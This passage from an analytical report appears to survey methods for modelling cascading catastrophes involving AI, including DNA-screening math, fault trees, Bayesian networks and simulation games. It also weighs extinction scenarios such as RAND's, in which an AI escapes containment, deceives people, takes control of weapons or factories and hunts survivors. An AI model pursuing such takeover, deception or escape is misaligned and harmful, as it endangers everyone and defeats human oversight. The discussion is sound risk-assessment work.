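The United States took a step towards this on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. A government agency will test the suppliers' screening, and machines that make DNA in a laboratory will have to block unauthorised jobs. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October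 2027.

The American policy on synthetic DNA doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals without federal money, a group that presumably includes most would-be terrorists. NTI wants Congress to extend it to every supplier. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only to new machines and only in the United States (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) is more hopeful about other countries, because foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep access to American customers.

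*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets 2030 targets for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and 90% to recognise a dangerous order in a realistic test. At those rates, a randomly chosen supplier would stop a dangerous order about 72% of the time. The real figure could be lower because an attacker would look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so Monrad and colleagues also want to make it hard to tell which suppliers are lax. AI also complicates screening, which has relied on similarity to known dangerous sequences and may miss new designs.

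Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against any epidemic, including a natural one. AI can also help. Chan and colleagues report that researchers used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus would evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to support new medicines and vaccines and prevent misuse, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

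Vaccine testing, manufacturing and delivery can limit how much AI speeds up the response to an outbreak. If designing a vaccine takes 20 days and these other steps take 280, an AI that designs it in one day shortens the total from 300 days to 281. Earlier detection may help more. If an outbreak doubles every ten days, detecting it 20 days sooner means facing a quarter as many cases. The company Radical Numerics says it has a model that can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, but for a warning to be useful, someone would also have to collect samples and act on the results.

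### Modelling both sides

A model that included only AI's help to attackers would overstate the risk, and one that included only vaccines would understate it. A simple formula can represent both:

Annual risk = (A × q × (1 − s) + L) × (1 − c)

A is the number of serious attempts at an attack each year, and q is the chance that an attempt would succeed if nobody screened DNA orders. Screening stops a share s of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. L is the number of dangerous laboratory leaks each year, and c is the chance that the response contains an outbreak. The formula approximates the annual probability when the result is small. The figures below are illustrative and are based on one serious attempt a year.

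| Case | q | s | L | c | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 1% | 50% | 0.005 | 50% | 0.5% |
| AI helps attackers and speeds up research | 4% | 50% | 0.01 | 50% | 1.5% |
| The same, with better screening | 4% | 72% | 0.01 | 50% | 1.1% |
| The same, with a better response instead | 4% | 50% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.9% |
| The same, with both | 4% | 72% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.6% |

Better screening reduces only the risk from attacks, while a better response also reduces the risk from accidents. With these numbers, the two together almost cancel out AI's effect. Different numbers could make AI a net benefit or leave most of the added risk in place, and the historical record is too short to show which numbers are right.

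Timing matters as much as the final values. If AI raised the annual risk to 1.5% in 2030 and the defences didn't improve until 2035, the chance of an epidemic in those five years would be about 7%, compared with about 3% if the defences were ready in 2030. Developers can release a new model in a day, but the American screening rules will take almost a year to come fully into force.

The formula also treats the response as separate from the hazard, which would be wrong in a cascade. A war that destroyed hospitals would lower c for every later outbreak. A runaway AI that controlled governments could lower c and s while raising q, so a modeller would have to change all three together.

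In Undheim and Ahmad's story where synthetic biology is the only disaster, governance is strong from the 2047 leak onwards. It begins to weaken in the version that adds runaway AI, but that version also includes climate change, which may be the reason.

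## Other methods for modelling a cascade

Modelling a cascade requires an estimate of how much each event changes the chance of the next one. The Stanford study's growth-rate method leaves out this estimate because Undheim and Ahmad decide in advance which disasters happen and when. Several other methods include it. The simplest is a list of pairs of events, and the most elaborate is an exercise in which people play presidents and chief executives and their actions are recorded.

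### Pairs of risks

Undheim worked on the simplest method in 2024. He searched the literature on risk, from disaster research to public health, and narrowed millions of search results to 60 papers. For each of the 36 pairwise interactions among his six dimensions, he looked for a good example and chose a short name. "TechGov" is the effect of technology on governance, and "GovTech" is the reverse. He modelled the names on "NaTech", an existing term for disasters that combine a natural hazard with an industrial accident, such as an earthquake that breaks open a chemical tank.

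The result is a vocabulary and a checklist. Undheim also judges six of the pairs, including TechGov, to be the most dire. But the pairs are very broad, since an AI-enabled coup and a faulty tax computer would both be TechGov, and Undheim gives no sizes or probabilities for them. The list also grows quickly, as there would be 216 triples, which Undheim thinks are too many to describe in one paper.

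He warns that correlation is probably more common than causation in his examples. Two risks can rise together because one causes the other, because each worsens the other, or because a third factor drives both. The difference matters for preventing a cascade. If wars and epidemics coincide only because poor government leads to both, preventing a war does nothing about the epidemic.

### Cross-impact analysis

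Cross-impact analysis, described by Koessler and Schuett in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), estimates how much each event in a set would change the probability of the others. An organisation lists the relevant events and asks experts how likely each one is, first by itself and then if each of the others happens. Software checks whether the answers are consistent, maps the strongest connections and generates possible futures. The analyst can then change one estimate at a time to see which ones affect the results most.

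In an illustrative example with three events, runaway AI has a probability of 10% over some period, nuclear war 5% and an engineered pandemic 3%. If AI runs away, the probability of war rises to 15% and that of a pandemic to 12%. War and a pandemic are connected only through runaway AI.

The 5% probability of war is an average over futures with runaway AI and futures without it. Futures with runaway AI contribute 10% × 15% = 1.5 percentage points. The other 3.5 points come from the 90% of futures without it, so the probability of war in those futures is 3.5 ÷ 90, or about 3.9%. The same calculation for the pandemic gives 2%.

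| | If AI runs away (10%) | If it doesn't (90%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 15% | 3.9% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 12% | 2% | 3% |
| Both | 1.8% | 0.08% | 0.25% |

Within each column, war and pandemic are independent, so their probabilities multiply. The overall chance of both is 10% × 1.8% plus 90% × 0.08%, which is 0.25%. Ignoring AI and multiplying 5% by 3% would give 0.15%.

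The common cause makes the two disasters tend to occur in the same futures. This raised the chance of getting both by two-thirds, although neither became more likely overall and neither caused the other. Runaway AI is present in 72% of the futures that contain both. The chance of all three events together is 0.18%, 12 times what it would be if they were independent.

The answer depends on what the experts meant by 5% and 3%. If they were thinking of a world without runaway AI, the risk from AI must be added to their estimates. The overall probability of war then rises to 6%, that of the pandemic to 3.9%, and that of both to about 0.32%. An analyst who doesn't ask which meaning the experts intended can easily count the effect of AI twice or leave it out.

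The method is useful for catching contradictions. In the example, runaway AI and war occur together in 1.5% of futures, which is 30% of the futures with a war. An expert who accepts the other figures must therefore believe that, if there is a war, the chance of runaway AI is 30%. Many people would find that surprising and want to revise at least one of their figures.

Cross-impact analysis can't show whether the estimates are right. Koessler and Schuett found no studies of how accurate it is. They found one long-term test of the Delphi method, which an organisation could use to collect the estimates. Participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 developments in the American mental health profession would happen over 30 years. That is a respectable record, but they could learn from the long history of mental health care, and runaway AI has no history to learn from. Avin (2024), in *Exploring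 Artificial Intelligence Futures*, treats expert surveys mainly as evidence of what people currently believe, because all the experts could be wrong in the same way.

The software can also miss rare events. It usually simulates many random futures, and Koessler and Schuett warn that this draws attention to the most likely ones. In a set of 1,000 simulated futures, the combination of runaway AI, war and pandemic would occur about twice on average, and about one set in six wouldn't include it at all. An analyst interested in extinction would have to search for these cases deliberately.

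The number of estimates also grows quickly, from nine for three events to 400 for 20 events. Collecting 400 can take months, and even then they would not determine the chance of three events happening together, because each estimate covers no more than two events.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from a particular accident and works backwards to its causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the method to the nuclear industry, where engineers use it to analyse system failures. The failure goes at the top, and its causes branch out below. The causes under an AND gate must all occur, while any one of those under an OR gate is enough. An event tree works forwards from a first event, such as a power cut, through the success or failure of each safeguard. The earlier calculation of how often a false alarm would lead to a nuclear launch was a small event tree.

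Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI that improves itself until it can dominate humanity. Six conditions must all hold:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People build a "seed AI" that can begin the process.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
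- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe.

Because an AND gate joins all six, preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. People can't change the first, and Nick Bostrom has argued that nobody could deter such a powerful AI. Governments and developers can therefore only try to influence the seed AI, its containment and its goals. Barrett and Baum attach five kinds of intervention to the tree: boards that review risky research, more safety research, enhancement of human abilities, restrictions built into the AI, and other AIs that keep it in check.

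They assigned no probabilities, because they considered most of the quantities too uncertain. A tree that treats its branches as independent would again miss the effect of a common cause. A race between states, for example, could make several of the six conditions likelier at once by encouraging people to build the seed AI sooner and spend less time on containment and goals. If each condition had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be 1.6%. Suppose instead that there is an even chance of a world in which every condition has an 80% probability and a world in which each has 20%. Each condition still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance of all six is now 13%.

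The choice of gate can matter even more. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of goal safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including a catch-all. They mark the gate "AND/OR?" and admit that nobody knows whether any one measure would be enough or whether all four are necessary. If each measure has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others, and any one is enough, safety fails less than 1% of the time. If all four are necessary, it fails 76% of the time.

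It is easy to confuse "and" with "or" when combining failures. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail "or" if the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but their next sentence restates this as the AI taking off "and" then not being contained. If each failure independently has a 50% chance, the first version gives a 75% chance that containment fails and the second gives 25%.

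Their tree also doesn't cover a whole cascade, because it ends with the AI using its power to cause a catastrophe. It leaves out a nuclear war that frightened governments start while the AI is still under control. A modeller would need to draw separate trees for the war and the pandemic and mark the causes they share. Koessler and Schuett suspect that fault trees and event trees alone are too simple for catastrophic AI risks, which involve broken parts as well as interactions between technical, economic and political events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that existing analyses of AI catastrophe are hard to use directly for setting priorities or comparing policies.

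### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent shared causes. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes occurring or not. The cross-impact example becomes a network with two arrows, one from runaway AI to war and one from runaway AI to pandemic. It needs five numbers: the 10% probability of runaway AI, and the probabilities of war and of pandemic, each with and without runaway AI.

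Leaving out arrows reduces the number of probabilities a modeller has to estimate. A complete description of 20 events that each either happen or don't would require over a million probabilities. If no event has more than two direct causes, 80 are enough. But leaving out an arrow assumes that one event has no direct effect on another, even if the modeller left it out only because nobody has studied the connection.

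The network also shows how to avoid the mistake Undheim warns about. If a nuclear war breaks out in the example, the probability of a pandemic rises from 3% to 5%, because the war is evidence that AI may have run away, and runaway AI makes a pandemic more likely. Preventing the war would leave the probability of a pandemic at 3%, though an analyst with only a table of wars and pandemics might infer from the correlation that it would fall. If the network's arrows correctly represent what causes what, preventing runaway AI would cut the pandemic risk to 2% and the war risk to 3.9%, and would reduce the chance of both happening by more than two-thirds.

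Barrett and Baum use influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with added boxes for decisions. A decision can affect each event differently. They suggest, for example, that review boards might work better against AI modelled partly on the brain, which could require large dedicated projects, than against AI that emerges from existing networks. If the diagram's tables were filled in with numbers, a government could compare what it would gain from each measure.

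An ordinary Bayesian network can't contain a loop, such as the one in the Stanford story about climate collapse and AI, where weak governments fail to control AI and AI then weakens governments further. A modeller can avoid the loop by repeating the events for each period, so that governments in 2040 affect AI in 2050, which affects governments in 2060. This adds timing to the model, but the modeller must either estimate the relationships separately for each period or assume that they stay the same.

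A group can start by drawing the loops without numbers, which Koessler and Schuett call causal mapping. Participants list events, group them, draw arrows between them and look for loops. Koessler and Schuett cite a map by Losi that includes a loop in which ineffective AI regulation reduces support for new regulation. This loop would help to explain why regulation keeps failing in the Stanford story, although the map can't show how strong the effect is.

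### Failure spreading through a network

Statisticians can estimate how strongly risks are connected if they have a record of past failures. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2013) starts with a World Economic Forum report for which more than 1,000 experts assessed 50 global risks. The experts scored the likelihood of each risk over the next ten years from 1 to 5 and named the pairs that influenced each other most. This gave 515 links, or about 20 for each risk.

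The researchers then searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide whether each risk was "active" in each month from 2000 to 2012. They compare their model to house fires in a city. Some houses catch fire by themselves, others catch fire from burning houses nearby, and the owners rebuild at a rate that doesn't depend on the nearby houses.

Only three numbers describe the whole process. The first, α, governs how easily risks start by themselves; β governs how easily they spread; and γ governs how long they last. If p is the experts' likelihood score converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and n linked risks remain active throughout, the probability that a risk starts within a decade is

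1 − (1 − p)^(α + βn)

Szymanski and colleagues chose α = 0.365 and β = 0.14, the values that made the historical record most probable. A risk with p = 0.5 then has a 22% chance of starting within a decade if none of its neighbours is active, 30% if one is, and 52% if five are.

The last figure is close to the experts' original 50%, and the model predicts about five or six active neighbours for a typical risk. The experts therefore seem to have included the usual amount of contagion in their estimates without separating it out. Szymanski and colleagues conclude the same, because a model with no contagion fits best when it uses the experts' figures almost unchanged. This is the double-counting problem from the cross-impact example, with real data. Adding extra probability for interaction to expert estimates of separate risks may count contagion twice.

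The model still fitted the record significantly better with contagion between risks than without it. In long simulations, contagion raised the number of risks active at a time from 10.75 to about 13.8. Severe income disparity was both the most likely risk to start by itself and the most contagious. Cyberattacks were likely to start but spread little. Failure of global governance was both likely to start and highly contagious, which somewhat supports Undheim and Ahmad's attention to governments.

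The researchers also switched off all spontaneous failures and let one risk spread by itself. A chain that began with a water supply crisis had more than a 1% chance of lasting over 10,000 months. They take this as a sign of how harmful the links are, but it more likely means that the model shouldn't be run for that long, since it assumes that the links and recovery rates of 2012 will still apply in 2800.

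Two of the model's assumptions make it unsuitable for runaway AI without changes. The first is that every active risk has the same effect on a given neighbour. In the formula, the effect depends on how vulnerable the neighbour is and how many of its linked risks are active, but not on which ones. None of the 50 risks concerns AI. If someone added it as a 51st, its activation would raise the figure in the example above from 52% to 57%, the same increase that organised crime or water shortage would cause.

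The second assumption is that risks that start easily also last long. This makes sense for income disparity, which is common and chronic, but not for a nuclear war. With p at 5%, an active risk in the model has an 83% chance of ending in any month. A nuclear war might be over in a month, but the damage to harvests and hospitals would last longer.

A modeller could give each risk its own strength and duration, but would have no history to estimate them from. Szymanski and colleagues also tested whether a risk's duration depends on the state of its neighbours, and found no such effect between 2000 and 2012. Nothing in those years resembled a global catastrophe, so the finding neither supports nor contradicts Undheim and Ahmad's view that recovery is much slower when several disasters coincide.

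The UN's Global Risk Report used scenarios to quantify linked risks. It selected the ten most interconnected risks from a survey and built four scenarios around them. These range from "Breakdown", in which countries fail to act together and the effects of natural hazards cascade, to "Breakthrough", in which strong joint action overcomes a global cybersecurity incident. Analysts then identified the main drivers of each scenario and entered them into International Futures, a computer model of 188 countries developed since the 1970s.

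This improves on changing 19 growth rates separately, because such a model can carry a shock in one area into others. But the analysts still had to assume which variables each event would affect and by how much. They could consult past epidemics for a disease outbreak, but they would be guessing about AIs that control governments, much as Undheim and Ahmad did.

### Grids of possible futures

Morphological analysis helps when nobody can agree on probabilities. The analyst divides a problem into questions, lists a few possible answers to each, and considers every combination. An illustrative grid for AI could have four questions with three answers each:

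| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Who leads in AI? | One state; a few companies; many developers |
| How fast is progress? | Slow; moderate; fast |
| How do the great powers get on? | Cooperation; rivalry; war |
| How much control do governments have over AI? | Strong; partial; none |

This makes 81 combinations. The analyst then removes the inconsistent ones. If strong government control is impossible with many developers, that rules out nine combinations. If it is also impossible with fast progress, that rules out nine as well, but three of these were already removed, so 66 remain. The analyst groups these into a few types and writes a story for each.

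In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) surveyed experts in government and industry on the likelihood and impact of different AI developments. The experts were confident that many AI agents would operate alongside one another, less certain about a single powerful agent, and increasingly worried about AIs that seek influence.

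According to Koessler and Schuett, cross-impact analysis then produced four groups of futures, each with different risks. In the first, progress is slow and countries turn inward. In the second, progress is moderate and power passes from states to the leading AI companies. The third has many limited AI systems spread across the economy, and the fourth has rapid, centralised progress that begins outside the West. Undheim's hybrid elite would fit most easily into the second group, where private groups can finance AI and governments are losing the ability to stop them.

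A grid is the best protection against forgetting a possibility. If Undheim and Ahmad had laid out their five disasters this way, it would have been obvious that none of them combined AI with war. But the grid doesn't show which of the 66 futures is likely, or the order of events within each one, such as whether "war" came before "no government control". It also contains only the questions somebody thought to ask, and adding more soon makes it unmanageable. Fourteen questions with three answers each give nearly 4.8 million combinations.

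### Simulation games

All the methods so far require someone to guess how leaders would react. In a simulation game, players take the roles of leaders and respond to events themselves. The organisers write a starting situation and rules, the players choose their actions each turn, and an umpire or a dice roll determines the results. The organisers get a record of the players' decisions and the reasons they gave for them.

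Avin compares ways of exploring the future of AI, including novels, books by single experts, surveys and workshops. He finds that predictions by experts from one field are often poor, partly because they lack feedback from outside that field. He considers participatory methods such as role-play perhaps the most promising, provided they are realistic, combine several fields and draw on data. This conclusion led to *Intelligence Rising*, the game that Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues studied.

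A game is useful because it can produce a link that nobody put into the model. A player who fears losing the AI race may attack a data centre, and another player may mistake the attack for the start of a war. The organisers do not have to estimate the probability of either step beforehand.

Counting how often an event happens in a game doesn't establish its real-world probability. If an event never happened in the 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, and the sessions were independent, its chance of happening in the game could still be as high as 7%. If it happened in about half of them, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. The real-world probability may also differ from the probability in the game, because players know that nobody will die, finish in hours, and may prefer an exciting move to a dull one.

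Organisers could play some sessions with runaway AI and others without it, then compare how often war breaks out. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 30%, they would need roughly 120 sessions of each kind. Language models could play that many in a day, but nobody has shown that they make the same decisions as human leaders would.

### Choosing a method for each link

No method handles timing, feedback, human reactions and missing data equally well.

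| Method | Timing | Feedback | Human response | When data are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise list | No | Names both directions | Only as a category | One example per pair is enough |
| Cross-impact analysis | One period | Only as correlation | Hidden in the estimates | Experts guess |
| Fault tree | Little | No | A safeguard works or fails | The structure is useful without numbers |
| Bayesian network | If events repeat by period | If events repeat by period | Can include decisions | Experts guess, and evidence can correct them |
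| Network model | Month by month | Yes | Only through recovery rates | Can't estimate the links |
| Morphological analysis | No | No | One of the questions | Needs no probabilities |
| Simulation game | Turn by turn | Yes | Players decide | Players and umpires improvise |

Of the links from AI to other risks, the one to biological attack best suits a fault tree. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classes it as a linear risk, in which one step leads to the next. Laboratory trials and tests of DNA suppliers can provide some of the numbers. The formula in the section on biological risk is already a small fault tree, because it requires an attack or a leak to occur and the response to fail. A fault tree would also suit a coup, which requires a plotter to have capable AI, control it and face too few people in a position to refuse.

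The same work warns that traditional methods suit tightly connected systems poorly, because parts that each work properly can together cause a disaster. Nuclear war fits that description. An event tree suits a false alarm considered alone, but the routes to nuclear war affect one another. A Bayesian network can show these dependencies, and a government could update it with new evidence, for example on submarine detection.

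A game is the most informative way to start modelling rivalry between states, because the result depends on what each side expects the other to do. Organisers could take starting situations from a grid of possible futures, so that they don't keep replaying the race between the United States and China. A network model or a world model like the UN's becomes more useful once hospitals, trade and food supplies begin to fail, but only if its builders replace recovery rates from ordinary years with much more pessimistic ones and show how much the results depend on those rates.

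Runaway AI affects all of these links at once, so separate models of each would miss their common cause. A sensible combined model would be a Bayesian network with AI at the top, a fault tree or event tree inside each branch, and repeated time periods to allow for feedback. Modellers could use games to look for arrows missing from the network. The probability that AI runs away at all would be the hardest number to supply. A modeller could report the results for values from 1% to 50%, which would at least show whether a government's best precaution depends on it.

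## Whether a cascade would end in extinction

Even a good estimate of the chance that a war and a pandemic strike together does not show whether anyone would survive them. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a disaster that killed 99.99% of them would leave about 820,000 survivors.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
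| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Even the disaster in the last row might therefore not end in extinction.

Known disasters are near or above the top of the table. In *Extinction of the human species*, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and that European diseases killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. One team of modellers thinks a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, leaving about 3 billion alive. Another team expects less soot and a milder outcome.

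Common terms for AI disasters obscure this gap. Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" to cover both an outcome with 820,000 survivors and one with none. People in the AI industry like to quote their "p(doom)", which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario. Two people who both say 10% may have quite different outcomes in mind.

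### What a story has to add

A collapse would lead to extinction only if some danger reached isolated people, lasted longer than they could hold out, and left any survivors unable to recover.

Most hazards could not easily reach everyone. Some people live on remote islands or in forests with little outside contact, and others would isolate themselves once they heard of a deadly disease. ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews one scenario designed to get round this problem, a "stealth" pandemic in which a disease with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone notices. But its inventors present it as a way civilisation could collapse, and infecting most of humanity still leaves out the people who are hardest to reach.

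Persistence matters because people can shelter from a temporary danger and live on stored food. A nuclear winter would last for years, but an organism that established itself in soil and water might never go away. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life. The group thinks these bacteria could probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

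Recovery could be very slow but still possible. If a population of 820,000 survivors grew by 1% a year, it would take about 925 years to return to 8.2 billion. With an illustrative extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of dying out before recovering would be about 60%. With a risk of 0.01% a year, it would be about 9%. The annual risk would presumably fall as the population grew, so assuming a constant risk exaggerates the danger in later centuries.

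Natural hazards alone would add little to the risk of extinction. Researchers have used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to estimate that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in any year, or less than about 0.1% over 925 years. For most of that record people were few and had no industry, so it is fairly relevant to a small group of survivors. It is less reassuring if the survivors have never farmed or hunted, or if the disaster has poisoned the places where they would need to do so.

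Cascades have wiped out species before. At the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, global warming, ocean acidification and a loss of oxygen in the seas reinforced one another in one of the five great mass extinctions. That supports Undheim and Ahmad's view that combined shocks are worse than single ones. But some of these interactions took thousands of years, and humans can protect themselves in ways those species could not, such as by storing grain and making vaccines.

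### RAND's search for a scenario

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician on RAND's 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. A single convincing scenario would disprove this. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate, but not whether it would try.

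Vermeer argues that even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, humans would not go extinct, because the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. This finding applies to today's weapons. Geist, a speaker at a RAND panel reported by The Debrief, agreed that existing weapons could probably not cause extinction, but thought a country could build an arsenal that plausibly would. A writer setting a story in 2075 can't simply assume that no country has built one.

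The researchers were less sure about pathogens. Vermeer thinks somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone they infected, and an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. According to extracts from the report in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers did not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out.

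Climate change caused by carbon dioxide also failed the test, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that AI's role in it is unclear.

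The gas scenario is the strongest of the three because everyone shares the atmosphere, so a single substance would both reach everyone and persist. Its weakness is that production would be hard to hide. Making 300 megatons over 20 years would mean producing 15 megatons a year of something nobody had a good reason to order, which would give inspectors a long time to notice. Inspection would no longer be a safeguard if the AI already controlled the factories and the inspectors, as it might in Undheim's story.

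The researchers list four things an AI would need in all three cases:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough
- the ability to keep going without human maintainers

Vermeer says an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, and that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident.

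The last requirement, that the AI no longer needs people, is probably the hardest to meet, because an AI that still needed them would lose its power supply before it could hunt down the survivors. Robots could remove this dependence, so progress in robotics is as relevant to extinction as progress in AI.

The requirement of an extinction objective is more doubtful. It makes sense for a plot that people would stop if they discovered it, but ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an AI that changes the environment on a huge scale for some other purpose and is indifferent to whether people survive. Nobody sets out to end the species in Critch and Tsimerman's machine economy either. Vermeer's claim about accidents therefore holds for his three cases but shouldn't be generalized to every route to extinction.

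Vermeer's team found evidence against its hypothesis but did not clearly refute it. The researchers identified a physical means of killing everyone, but no convincing account of how an AI would come to use it. Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about, though "not absurd" to consider possible. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring of disease, all of which would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone. He also opposes halting AI development because people care about its benefits, but his three cases can't support that judgement.

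### An opponent that comes back

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning group, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that three researchers can't predict the plans of something much cleverer than they are. A commenter under the article answered that a critic should at least offer one concrete method that RAND missed. RAND's failure to find a route is weak evidence that none exists, but nobody can check the claim that an AI would find one unless the claim includes a specific method.

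The Observatory's better argument is that an AI could take control first and kill people later. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI with that kind of control over everyone could cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

The main difference between an AI with a lasting aim and an accident, such as a leaked virus, is that the AI could look for survivors and attack them again. In an invented example where each attack kills 90% of the remaining people, the expected number of survivors falls from 820,000 to 82,000 after one attack and to less than one after six.

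That calculation assumes the last few people are as easy to find as everyone before them, but each attack would leave behind the people who hide best. If the share killed halved with every attack, from 90% to 45%, then 22.5% and so on, the number of survivors would level off at just under 28,000 however many attacks followed, well above the few thousand Vermeer mentions.

The argument depends on several other assumptions. The AI must keep the same aim for years while it repairs or replaces parts of itself. It must run its own power stations and factories, which is RAND's fourth requirement. The Observatory suggests that an AI could hire people for any physical work, but that works only while there are people to hire. The AI must also want the last survivors dead. A few thousand people in the Arctic might be no threat to it, though they could still die if it needed their land or changed their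 climate.

The AI's control must also last. One commenter on the article argues that once people have lost control, they will probably not regain it, so the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. The Dutch example is poor support for this, because Allied armies ended the occupation within five years. An AI that ruled the whole world would face no outside army, but it could still break down, split into rival systems or change its aims.

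The same commenter who asked for a concrete method also complains that the Observatory has changed its standard, since loss of control doesn't make a nuclear weapon any deadlier. That is true of the weapon, but an AI's control would affect the other half of the problem, because rulers can find people, cut off their food and forbid them to organise. Even so, control wouldn't lead to extinction unless the AI had a further reason to kill.

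### Five questions for the runaway AI story

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki argue that each stage of a catastrophe needs its own evidence. Evidence that an AI can escape from a laboratory does not establish that the damage would spread, and evidence that the damage would spread does not establish that it would be permanent. They give no probability of extinction.

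Their approach leads to five questions about any extinction scenario: what starts the harm, how it spreads, why the barriers against it fail, what happens to the survivors, and why the result is permanent. The table applies these questions to "Runaway AI by 2075".

| Question | What happens in the story | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it? | Unforeseen changes in supercomputers around 2050 | What changed, and what the AIs then want |
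| How does it spread? | Allied groups help AIs take over key institutions | A harm that reaches people who live outside those institutions |
| Why do barriers fail? | Attempts to block the AIs fail for 25 years | Who tries, and why they lose |
| What happens to survivors? | Social conditions improve slowly and conflicts multiply | A cause of death for everyone |
| Why is it permanent? | The AIs are "unstoppable" | Why nobody could reverse their rule later |

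The story at least partly explains how AI's influence spreads, since people with money and power have an interest in bringing AI into banks and ministries. It is weakest on the last two questions, which determine whether the result is extinction or some other disaster.

Undheim and Ahmad largely admit this in their conclusion, writing that even the monster scenario "did not immediately take us all the way towards humanity's extinction". In their scenario combining economic collapse, climate disaster and failed governance, a few hundred isolated indigenous communities remain relatively intact. If there were 300 of them with 150 people each, 45,000 people would be alive, many times the number Vermeer thinks could revive the species. But they would be scattered, and a community of 150 could easily die out if it never met another.

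Undheim and Ahmad's historical precedents also concern collapse. They name the fall of the Maya and of Rome, and the end of the British Empire and of the Third Reich, as negative cascades. In every case most of the population, or its descendants, lived on under other rulers. Undheim and Ahmad suggest that the gap between their worst scenario and extinction leaves room for measures that help societies cope with disasters. This conclusion is sensible, but calling the stories extinction scenarios makes it harder to notice.

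### Alive but no longer in charge

The Sienickis distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. In irreversible collapse, people survive but can never rebuild a civilisation with a worthwhile future. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even rich, but have lost all meaningful influence over what happens to the world and have no realistic way to regain it.

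Undheim's story comes closest to disempowerment, but it doesn't fit neatly because the ruling class is partly human. The Sienickis acknowledge that their measure of human agency doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people, so it can't be used to decide whether humanity is still in charge if a few thousand cyborgs rule.

Permanence is hard to establish here too. The hybrid class is in power by 2070 and the story ends in 2075. Five years of rule, or even fifty, would be weak evidence that nobody could ever end it. The Sienickis make the same point about collapse, that failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove recovery is impossible. A claim of permanence needs a reason why the situation can't be reversed, such as machines that do all the work and fight all the wars, so that people have nothing to withhold.

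Some people think disempowerment is the more important danger. The Debrief reports that Boudreaux, a speaker at the RAND panel, said the existential risk of AI includes a future in which people no longer engage in meaningful activity or feel connected to one another. Others would consider such a future far less bad than extinction. This disagreement is about values, so better modelling won't settle it.

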